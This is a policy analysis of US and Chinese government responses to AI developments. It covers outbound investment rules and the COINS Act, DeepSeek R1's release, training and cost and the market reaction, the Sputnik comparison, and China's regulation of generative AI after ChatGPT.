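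The Act gave the Treasury 450 days to write regulations, until 13 March 2027. The Treasury released its proposal on 22 October 2026 and asked for comments by 7 December. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) bases the new rule on the Defense Production Act. The 2025 rule remains in effect until the new one is final and would continue to apply to earlier deals.

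The proposal is much stricter about AI. It replaces the limits on purpose and computing with a ban on investing in companies that develop any "SI system", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The name is misleading because the definition doesn't depend on how capable the system is. Akin explains that it covers robots, autonomous vehicles and software that extends another company's model, and expects the ban to reach most Chinese AI companies. The notification tier for AI would disappear. A new exemption for investments up to $50,000 would not help anyone investing in AI, because it applies only to notifiable deals, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Amidi's investment in Noematrix would probably be illegal under the proposal.

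The Treasury justifies dropping the computing limits by arguing that no single measure separates advanced models from the rest. National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI* reports the Treasury's argument that developers now improve models in ways other than adding computing power, such as training on artificially generated data. This is a fair criticism of the 10^25 limit, given the figures for DeepSeek. But banning investment in every AI developer avoids the problem by no longer trying to distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones.

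### Was the emergency necessary?

The COINS Act shows that a government can restrict investment in foreign AI without declaring an emergency. The Act is an ordinary statute, and it is the strictest version of the policy so far. It will probably last longer than a presidential order would have, because a later president could have withdrawn Biden's order alone but would need Congress to repeal the Act.

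Declaring an emergency let the government act sooner. Investors came under the first rule in January 2025, while the COINS Act's rule is not due until March 2027. Congress also had a working programme to copy, which may have made the Act easier to pass, and the Act might not exist without Biden's order.

But Congress had been discussing outbound investment since 2016, seven years before the order, and had repeatedly failed to agree on a law. This weakens the argument, because Biden was using emergency powers to get around a political deadlock, not to respond to a crisis that left no time to legislate.

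The Congressional Research Service reports that the Act's provisions last for seven years, so Congress will have to decide around the end of 2032 whether to keep them. The emergency has no final date. When Trump continued it eight months after signing the Act, the existing rule still depended on it. Once the new rule takes effect, the emergency will add little to the statute's investment controls, but a president may want to keep it for IEEPA's other powers over Chinese technology.

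Emergency powers can also carry heavier penalties. Biden's order lets the Treasury refer suspected crimes to the attorney general. The proposed rule provides only for civil penalties and forced sales, according to National Law Review.

### Has it slowed Chinese AI?

The order requires the Treasury to give the president a yearly assessment, as far as practicable, of whether the restrictions work. There is little public evidence on whether they do. The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in the rule's first 21 months. This count leaves out deals that nobody reported, like Amidi's, and deals that investors abandoned because of the rule, which would account for most of its effect.

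The Treasury expects the proposed rule to cover about 200 deals a year. The Tribune's *US Treasury proposes expanding investment curbs on Chinese AI, biotech firms* (2026), relaying a report in The Epoch Times, says this estimate is based on about 300 investments by nearly 230 American investors over three years, adjusted upwards for deals that may have gone unreported. That's few deals for a national emergency, though a single one could matter if it helped the right company.

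American venture capital investment in China had already fallen sharply before the August 2023 order, from about $33 billion in 2021 to under $10 billion in 2022, according to the data company PitchBook. The Chinese government had cracked down on the country's technology companies, and the economy was slowing. Some investors may also have expected restrictions, since American officials had discussed them openly. This earlier fall makes it hard to work out how much of the later decline the order caused.

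The order also can't restrain Chinese companies that don't need American money. A Chinese hedge fund funded DeepSeek, which released R1 less than three weeks after the rule took effect.

China's commerce ministry objected to the order the day after Biden signed it. The ministry accused the United States of abandoning the market economy and fair competition it had long promoted, warned of damage to global supply chains, and reserved the right to take countermeasures.

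### Too narrow, too broad, or not an emergency

Some members of Congress think the restrictions are too narrow because purchases of shares and other passive investments also support Chinese companies in strategic industries, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Treasury answers that it targeted investments likely to bring both money and less tangible benefits, such as advice and contacts. Someone who buys a few shares on an exchange usually pays the previous owner, so the company gets neither money nor advice. This is a good reason to exempt ordinary share trading, but a weaker one for exempting purchases of new shares that a company sells to raise money.

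Some business groups have the opposite concern. According to the Congressional Research Service, they supported the programme's narrow design but worried that foreign companies would take any business Americans lost in China. If a Gulf or European fund replaces an American one, the Chinese company still gets its money and the American investor loses the profit. Biden told officials to work with allies on the problem, and Congress later made this a legal requirement. The proposed ban would give business groups more to object to, because it would also cover much of Chinese biotechnology, including companies that develop ordinary medicines.

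Defenders of the restrictions argue that American investment can help China develop military technology. Paul Rosen, the Treasury official responsible for investment security under Biden, said in Capacity Media's *US Treasury Department restricts US investments in Chinese AI, chips* that the technologies covered are fundamental to future weapons, surveillance and codebreaking, and that American managerial help and contacts must not contribute to them. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can", according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, similarly presented the Amidi fine as part of preserving American technological leadership, according to Mondaq's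 *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

One can accept all of these arguments for restricting investment and still doubt that China's progress was an emergency. A long-term strategy is by definition not sudden, and the government took almost 17 months to restrict anyone. A defender could reply that IEEPA does not require a threat to be sudden, and that the harm from slow progress may be hard to undo by the time it becomes obvious. The Treasury also spent much of those 17 months hearing from the people it was about to regulate, which probably improved the rule. That reply is enough to defend the order's legality, but it does less to show that the president needed emergency powers for a problem lawmakers had been debating for seven years.

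## Why did DeepSeek R1 not produce an emergency declaration?

The emergency over Chinese technology was already 17 months old when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, worry about the model caused the largest one-day loss of value for any American company up to then. Investors and politicians were comparing R1 to Sputnik. Donald Trump, a week into his second term, did not declare a new emergency. The most likely reason is that he didn't see R1 as much of a threat. On the evening of the crash he called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, but also said a cheaper way of building AI was good news.

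### From the release to the crash

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before giving an answer. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the model. It also released six smaller models trained on R1's output, two of them based on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output to run R1 on its own computers, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

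The Western media took nearly a week to notice R1, according to *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025). By 24 January R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one of the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. DeepSeek's free app reached the top of the App Store. On Sunday 26 January Marc Andreessen, a prominent venture capitalist, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*).

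On Monday 27 January Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI, lost 17% of its value, or $589 billion. The previous record for a one-day loss, also Nvidia's, was about $279 billion, according to The Edge Singapore. American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in total. Investors had priced Nvidia on the assumption that better AI would need more and more of its chips, and R1 suggested that better AI might need fewer.

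Investors who sold shares after R1's release may have been wrong to expect lower demand for computing. Fortune's *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake-up call* (2025) raised the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. Microsoft and Meta kept their spending plans, and share prices partly recovered within the week. A year later Siegler, in *DeepSought*, called the episode "more of a hiccup". A fall in share prices that partly reverses within days is weak evidence of the kind of economic threat that IEEPA covers.

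### What was new in R1

Developers had often taught language models to solve problems by training them on human-written solutions. DeepSeek relied instead on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and the training process rewards those that work. OpenAI had said it used reinforcement learning for o1 but kept the details secret, while DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

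DeepSeek began with V3, a general model that it had released in December 2024, and gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check. For each problem, the training worked like this:

1. The model writes 16 attempted solutions.
2. A simple program rewards each attempt, mainly for reaching the right answer.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.
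4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the attempts that scored above average more likely in future, and the others less likely.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt had been right, it would have scored about 3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem counts for more. Comparing the attempts with each other also takes less computing than an older method that trains a second model to judge them.

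DeepSeek first tried this without showing the model any worked solutions. During training, that version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a difficult American school mathematics contest. Its answers grew longer, and it rechecked its own steps more often. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added example solutions and further rounds of training to produce R1.

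| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. By these scores, R1 was about level with o1 in mathematics and programming, and behind it in science and general knowledge. OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, in December but had not yet released it. R1 narrowed the capability gap without putting China ahead.

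### What the $6 million paid for

Much of the alarm came from reports that DeepSeek had trained R1 for less than $6 million. The number comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and refers to V3, the model that DeepSeek later turned into R1. DeepSeek counted the hours that its Nvidia H800 chips had worked and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek stated plainly that its cost figure covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the chips. In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, Meyer (2025) attached the figure to R1, as many people did, but warned that it excluded research. Goodrich cites outside estimates closer to $100 million once engineering and other accumulated costs are included. He adds that DeepSeek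 had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021 and had long been experimenting on its own supercomputer.

DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 itself in September 2025, in a peer-reviewed version of the paper in the journal Nature. It was $294,000, again at $2 an hour: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training examples and $82,000 for R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that adding the cost of V3 brings the total to about $5.87 million. The January headlines were therefore roughly right about the cost of the final training, but they probably left out most of what DeepSeek had spent developing the models.

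The review also addressed press reports that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples but acknowledged that V3's training text came from the web and so would have included some AI-written material. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, couldn't be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work showed that the method could succeed without copying.

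The true cost matters for policy because restrictions on chip sales could do little to hold back a rival that could match a leading American model from scratch for $6 million. They would slow a company much more easily if it needed $100 million and a large stock of American chips.

### Was it a Sputnik moment?

On the day of the crash, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told Congress in *Artificial Intelligence* that the news from China "has been called" AI's Sputnik moment, and warned that the country would fall behind if Congress did not lead. He wanted Congress to continue its work on AI and did not ask for an emergency declaration. Four days later, Rampell (2025), one of Andreessen's partners, recalled Sputnik in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* as the scare that put Americans on the moon. Their firm invests in technology companies, many of which would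 benefit from cheap open models, so it had a financial interest in treating R1 as a spur to American effort.

Foreign policy researchers were more sceptical. In *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts saw few meaningful parallels between DeepSeek and Sputnik. DeepSeek had bought its H800 chips before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023, he wrote, so the restrictions may not yet have had their full effect. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques, could copy the rest from its publications, and had more computing power to use them with. Roberts thought China would be more likely to overtake the United States by using cheap AI throughout its economy, or by succeeding with an approach to AI that American companies had neglected.

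Yasir Atalan made a similar case in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He wrote that DeepSeek depended on American chips, whereas the Soviets had built Sputnik largely without American help. He also saw AI as a contest of many small steps, with each side building on the other's published work. But he warned that the next Chinese advance could be a real Sputnik moment if the United States did not invest more and change its export rules.

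The views collected in *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025) show that the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, was divided. Michael Horowitz thought American companies were still ahead but that being first might bring only a limited advantage. Rush Doshi described two camps. One believed DeepSeek had a secret supply of advanced chips, so export controls still mattered. The other believed it had got round the controls through engineering, chip purchases or both, and that the controls were a mistake. Doshi himself thought it was too early to weaken the controls. Goodrich thought it was too early to call R1 a Sputnik moment, although he estimated that the American lead, once thought to be two years, had shrunk to perhaps three to six months.

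R1 was also easier for Americans to examine than Sputnik had been. The United States took almost four years to establish the true size of the Soviet missile force, but anyone with enough computers could test R1 on the day it came out. Most of the uncertainty was about DeepSeek's chips, which outsiders could not count, and people who wanted tighter or looser export controls could each find an estimate that supported their position.

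### "A positive"

Trump spoke to House Republicans at his Miami golf resort on 27 January. The official record, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), gives the time as 5:33 p.m., about an hour and a half after the stock market closed. He said American companies needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win", but that if the reports about DeepSeek were true, Americans could spend less and hopefully reach "the same solution". Townhall quotes him promising to "unleash our tech companies".

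Not all of Trump's allies were as positive. The headline of Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) contrasts him with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that he was confident in the United States but that "we can't be complacent". Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that national security officials would be less positive than people interested in the technology, but this was a prediction rather than an account of anything those officials had said.

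### What did the government do next?

Some measures that people describe as responses to DeepSeek came too early to be responses to the crash. Everything above the device-ban row in the table happened before 27 January.

| Date | Measure | Connection with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | Biden announces limits on AI chip exports to most countries | None: it came before R1 |
| 20 January | Trump revokes Biden's main order on AI safety | None: he had promised this during his campaign |
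| 21 January | Companies announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, at the White House | None: they had planned it before R1 |
| 23 January | Trump orders an AI action plan within 180 days | No known connection |
| From 24 January | Federal agencies and states restrict DeepSeek on government devices | Direct |
| April | The government restricts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Partial |
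| July to December | The government allows H20 sales again, then approves sales of the stronger H200 | No direct connection |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | Indirect |
| 24 November | Trump launches the Genesis Mission | Inference only |

In Miami, Trump cited one of the earlier measures, telling the Republicans that he had revoked Biden's AI rules the week before, according to The Daily Wire's *Should Be A Wake-Up Call*. Sacks argued that R1 proved Trump right to revoke them, since China had not held its companies back with similar rules. But Meyer points out that China had adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies.

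Device bans were the clearest reaction to R1. The Navy told its personnel to avoid DeepSeek on 24 January, three days before the crash, so the bans began as a security precaution rather than a response to the stock market. NASA and the state of Texas banned it from their devices a week later. The main worry was that the app sends users' data to China. In December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, in the same defence act that contained the COINS Act. None of this needed a declaration, because agencies can decide what software their staff use.

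DeepSeek clearly influenced the debate in Congress over chip exports, but its influence on the decision to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip is less certain. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just below the American limits, and members of both parties called for restrictions on it after R1's release, as Goodrich reports. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer and did not mention R1. The day after Nvidia disclosed the restriction, a House committee published a report on DeepSeek and asked Nvidia about its sales.

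In July, Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences after all, and officials linked the change to trade talks. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government that regarded Chinese AI as an emergency would be unlikely to let China buy better chips. Some of Trump's advisers, however, defended the sales on strategic grounds, arguing that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Chinese chipmakers and help them improve.

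The AI Action Plan contained more than 90 recommendations, including faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies, and official tests of Chinese models. It also encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, on the grounds that they could become a worldwide standard. R1's popularity probably strengthened that argument. In its advice to the White House on the plan, OpenAI had cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was shrinking. But Trump ordered the plan four days before the crash, so R1 did not prompt it, though it may have influenced some of its contents.

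The Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy programme to connect the government's supercomputers and scientific data and use AI to speed up research. Trump's order compares the programme's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and refers to a race for technological dominance, but it doesn't mention DeepSeek. The order came ten months after the crash, and there would have been other reasons for such a programme without R1, including the usefulness of AI in science. Despite the wartime comparison, Trump launched it with an ordinary executive order.

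### Why was the response weaker than in 1957?

In the Marginal Revolution post *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, economist Alex Tabarrok argues that Sputnik made Americans more ambitious while DeepSeek made them defensive, and he asks his readers to explain why. Funding for science and education rose after Sputnik, whereas after R1 Trump proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 56% and the National Institutes of Health's by nearly 40%. Tabarrok also cites high tariffs, attacks on universities and the departure of foreign scientists.

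Part of his contrast has weakened since he wrote, because Congress rejected most of the proposed science cuts for 2026 and the Genesis Mission began. There was also little reason to think the cuts were a response to DeepSeek, since Trump had other quarrels with universities and federal agencies.

Probably the best explanation, which Tabarrok mentions himself, is that large technology companies now spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the entire federal government does. In 1957 only a government could build rockets and satellites on the necessary scale, whereas in 2025 companies reacted to R1 within days. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to bring forward some releases, and Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out what DeepSeek had done. But private companies do not usually pay for schools or for basic research with no obvious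 product, so their spending explains the government's weak response better than it justifies it.

Party politics may have mattered too. Lyndon Johnson had a Senate majority in 1957 and could open hearings, while Schumer was in the minority and could only give a speech.

### Explaining the missing declaration

Trump was willing to declare emergencies. On the day DeepSeek released R1, he declared one over energy and another over the Mexican border, and in April he declared one over trade. Several reasons could explain why he did not declare one over R1, and some have stronger evidence than others.

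Trump could already use the 2023 emergency over Chinese technology to impose further restrictions, and the Commerce Department could limit chip exports under a 2018 law that requires no emergency. A new declaration would therefore have added little to the government's powers. However, there is no public evidence that officials considered one and rejected it for this reason, and Trump declared some other emergencies despite similar overlap.

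R1 also came from a private company. Goodrich describes DeepSeek as an outlier with no strong connection to the Chinese government, although its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with China's premier on the day of the release. But three other Chinese laboratories announced competing models at about the same time, and Atalan thinks the government probably coordinated the releases. He gives no direct evidence beyond the timing, and companies often hurry to publish before the Lunar New Year holiday. DeepSeek's private ownership may have made R1 less alarming, but IEEPA does not require a foreign government to be behind the threat.

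R1 also had not visibly hurt anyone except the shareholders who lost money on 27 January, and DeepSeek caused those losses by offering a cheaper product. This probably made a declaration less tempting, though that is also an inference. But possible harm was enough for the 2026 grid emergency, and officials were worried enough about how DeepSeek handled data to ban it from their own devices.

The best-documented reason is that Trump wanted to respond by speeding up American AI. He said so on the day technology stocks crashed, and his administration's later measures mostly fit that aim. He also hoped American companies would learn to build AI as cheaply as DeepSeek had. IEEPA is a poor tool for speeding up American AI because it provides no money for laboratories or data centres. It also could not have recalled the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

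## How did the Chinese state respond to ChatGPT?

China faced a similar challenge from an American product two years before R1 alarmed American investors. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by March 2023 China's science minister had publicly conceded that Chinese developers might need some time to match it. The Chinese government discouraged access to ChatGPT, regulated domestic chatbots, and helped companies find chips and data. It used ordinary rules and industrial policy, without declaring an emergency.

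### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

China had already had one AI shock from abroad before ChatGPT. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top Chinese player. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment, and Quartz, citing a New York Times report, attributed the plan's ambitions "in no small part" to the matches.

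The plan itself offers less support for this story. Its opening account of China's situation, in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan' (2017)*, doesn't mention AlphaGo. The State Council wrote instead that other developed countries were adopting AI strategies, that China's economy needed a new source of growth, and that AI could help with an ageing population. It admitted that China lagged in chips, basic theory and talent.

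Officials may have preferred not to credit a foreign Go program, so the timing is better evidence. The State Council completed the plan on 8 July 2017, six weeks after Ke's defeat, which is very little time to write a long document with industry targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. An earlier AI plan from May 2016, in CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, was meant to carry out a State Council policy issued in 2015, before DeepMind had announced AlphaGo.

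*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) attributes the 2017 plan mainly to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and linked AI to almost every other notable science programme. AlphaGo probably gave the ministry a good argument, as Sputnik had for supporters of federal school aid. It may also have made the plan more ambitious, but it doesn't seem to have started the planning.

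Rogier Creemers also argued that the plan was "not a moonshot". The moon programme had one clear goal, whereas the Chinese plan had dozens, from cheaper healthcare to better city transport, with little explanation of how to reach them. The State Council wanted the market to lead and companies to choose the technology. According to *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018), the large Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

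### A chatbot that China could not officially use

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. Chinese users got around this with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, or with dozens of small programs inside Tencent's messaging app WeChat whose developers said they connected to ChatGPT. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao also offered ready-made ChatGPT accounts.

In February 2023 Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, not to offer access to ChatGPT, and that companies had to report to regulators before launching similar services. ThePrint and Tech Wire Asia's *China denies local tech giants the right to offer ChatGPT-like services* repeated the story, but it relies on Nikkei's unnamed sources. Tencent suspended some of the WeChat programs, which is consistent with the report.

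The early objections were largely political. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, warned on social media that ChatGPT could help the American government spread disinformation. Chen's *For the Chinese government, ChatGPT may be an advance* cites a computer scientist at Tsinghua University who said China feared the United States would use the technology in ideological warfare. These worries are about what Chinese readers would see from a chatbot, and they would apply even if Chinese companies had been ahead.

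The science minister, Wang Zhigang, was much calmer. In February he called ChatGPT "very hot indeed" and talked about ethical regulation. On 5 March, in CCTV+'s *China-Minister Interviews/Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said China had researched the field for years but might still need time to reach OpenAI's level. He hoped for more good results "whether by Chinese companies or foreign companies". According to Global Times' *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (2023), he compared building a chatbot to football, where everyone dribbles and shoots but few are as good as Messi.

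### One sentence from the Politburo

The Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, discussed the economy on 28 April 2023. The official summary, Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), contains one sentence on AI: "Importance must be attached to the development of artificial general intelligence", while creating a good environment for innovation and "remaining on high alert against risks". It comes just after a passage on charging points for electric cars, and the rest of the summary covers matters such as housing, local government debt and grain.

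Newspapers connected the sentence with ChatGPT, including the South China Morning Post in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. The timing makes this likely. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, this was the first Politburo summary to promote general AI, which the 2017 plan and its successors had rarely mentioned.

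The official English version probably makes the sentence sound more dramatic than the Chinese does. The Chinese term can mean either artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work, or general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. Heide also translates the last clause more mildly, as a call to attach importance to preventing risks. The Chinese is closer to routine advice to develop a promising technology carefully, though the official English might suggest that leaders were racing towards superhuman AI and frightened of it.

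Xi Jinping chaired another meeting a month later, this time on national security. It called for better security governance of AI and internet data, and for safeguarding "political security", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023). The leadership was therefore treating AI as both a source of growth and a danger to the party's control.

### What regulators changed between April and August

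On 11 April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The final version, called the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August. The table compares the draft in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

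| Subject | Draft | Interim Measures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as public services | Public services only | Looser |
| Political content | Output must reflect "Socialist Core Values" and may not promote subversion or separatism | The same, plus a ban on harming the nation's image | Kept and slightly widened |
| Accuracy of output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve it | Looser |
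| Training data | Providers must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities | Looser |
| Security assessment | All public services | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people | Looser on paper |
| Banned output | Filter it and retrain the model within three months | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities | No deadline, but a new duty to report |
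| Users' data | Users must give real names; no profiling of users | Neither rule appears, but providers may not collect unnecessary personal data | Mostly looser |
| Inspections | Providers describe their data and algorithms | Providers explain them and also give technical and data support | Tighter |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No separate fine; the authorities can suspend a service | Looser |
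| Foreign services | No separate provision | The regulator can have services that break the rules blocked | Tighter |
| Help for developers | One general article | Support for chips, shared computing and public training data | Expanded |

The change in scope probably mattered most. Under the final rules, a bank that builds a chatbot only for its own staff needs no security assessment and doesn't have to check the model's answers for socialist values. If the bank opens the chatbot to customers, the rules on content apply. The draft's Chinese wording was ambiguous and may have been meant to cover only public services, so the change may partly have been a clarification.

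The accuracy rules changed because no company could have obeyed the originals. Language models generate false statements, and their training text comes from an internet full of errors. The final text still obliges providers to take effective measures, though not to guarantee accuracy, so *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) goes a bit too far in describing the new data provisions as guidelines.

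Some of the other concessions were smaller than they look. The largest fine in the draft was about $14,500, a small sum for Alibaba, and regulators could still use the heavier penalties in China's data and cybersecurity laws. Almost any popular chatbot can influence public opinion, so most consumer services probably still needed a security assessment. The Cybersecurity Law's real-name rules also remained in force.

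*China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, attributes several of the changes to comments from research institutes and companies such as Baidu and SenseTime. Six more agencies signed the final version, including the science, industry and economic planning ministries, whose job is to promote technology. The Politburo's sentence came between the draft and the final version and may have strengthened their position, though there is no direct evidence of this.

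*Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) calls the final rules "significantly relaxed" and describes a government trying both to censor AI and to lead in it. To do both, regulators gave researchers and businesses more freedom to build models but kept control of the content models could show the public. Within three weeks of the rules taking effect, eleven companies had reportedly received approval to offer services.

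### Chips, subsidies and a rush of chatbots

Chinese companies began working on chatbots before the rules came out. *China's ChatGPT Fever* (Zhang, 2023) reports that every major Chinese technology company was working on one by 21 February 2023, and that a co-founder of the food delivery company Meituan had come out of retirement promising to build a Chinese OpenAI. In mid-March Baidu showed its Ernie Bot in a recorded demonstration. Alibaba followed, and the game developer NetEase planned characters that could react to what players typed. Fortune (2023) reported that state media were soon warning against too much excitement about AI.

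The government of the city of Beijing, where many of the leading developers work, published two support plans in the weeks after the Politburo meeting. Heide describes the main measures:

- Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre would pool and subsidise computing for teams building large models. The city would look for more in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei.
- Nine founding members would form a "data partnership" to supply training text, and the city would consider opening more of its own records.
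- Researchers would get support for more efficient algorithms and for new approaches to general AI.
- Independent non-profit bodies would develop tests for models, and the city also wanted research on making AI systems do what people intend.

City officials called the need for computing "urgent". The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so Chinese companies learned what large models could do just as the chips for training them became harder to buy. Better planning in China could ease the shortage but not end it, because American policy was part of the cause.

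The support later grew into a national industrial policy. *Full Stack* (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, a national network to pool computing from public and private data centres, and vouchers that reduce companies' computing costs. RAND expects these policies to speed up Chinese AI, but it credits private companies with most of the growth so far. It also found that the state had wasted some of its AI chips by allocating them inefficiently. By June 2025, fewer than ten models had been trained on chips from Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

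DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese success after ChatGPT, may have benefited from China's universities and wider spending on talent, but it was a hedge fund's project rather than one officials had chosen and funded.

### What counts as an emergency in China?

Under China's constitution, the standing committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, can declare a "state of emergency" for the whole country or an entire province, and the State Council can declare one for part of a province. The national government did not use this power even for COVID-19.

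Officials much more often deal with what Chinese law calls a "sudden incident". The national emergency response plan, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in Chinese, defines this as an event that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious harm to society, and requires emergency measures. The plan has four categories:

- natural disasters, such as floods and earthquakes;
- accidents, which include nuclear accidents and failures of cybersecurity or data security;
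- public health incidents, such as epidemics and unsafe food;
- threats to public order, such as terrorism, mass protests, financial crises and incidents involving foreign countries.

The central government released this version on 25 February 2025 to replace one from 2005. It is the first to include AI risks explicitly, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Three days later, at a Politburo study session, Xi placed AI under public security, along with disaster prevention and food safety, and leaders called for preventing harm.

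A standards body later issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but they mention the risks of the most advanced models only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. The 2026 five-year plan also calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to the same group's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. The State Council put a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plan in 2023, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the law had not passed by October 2026.

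There is no sign that the government declared any kind of emergency over ChatGPT. Neither the science minister nor the Politburo mentioned one. The Interim Measures cite ordinary laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress as their legal basis. Regulators may have given private instructions, as Nikkei's report suggests, but a secret state of emergency would make little sense because the constitution requires a public proclamation.

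ChatGPT would also have been a poor fit for the definition of a sudden incident. It arrived suddenly, but it harmed few people in China, and officials could handle its political risks by restricting access. Falling behind a foreign company is not in any of the four categories. IEEPA is broader in this respect because it also covers economic threats. An attack on Chinese networks using a foreign model would fit the Chinese definition much better, so Chinese alarm in 2026 over American models capable of such attacks is a different case.

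### Was the state leading a race?

China's 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. In Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), Xi called for self-reliance and for using China's "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide". The plan and Xi's remarks fit the common account that the state ordered China to catch up and companies obeyed. But the plan was more than five years old when ChatGPT came out, and it had not led a Chinese company to build such a product first. RAND also finds Chinese leaders more interested in useful applications, such as robots and medicine, than in the race to general AI that Americans often discuss.

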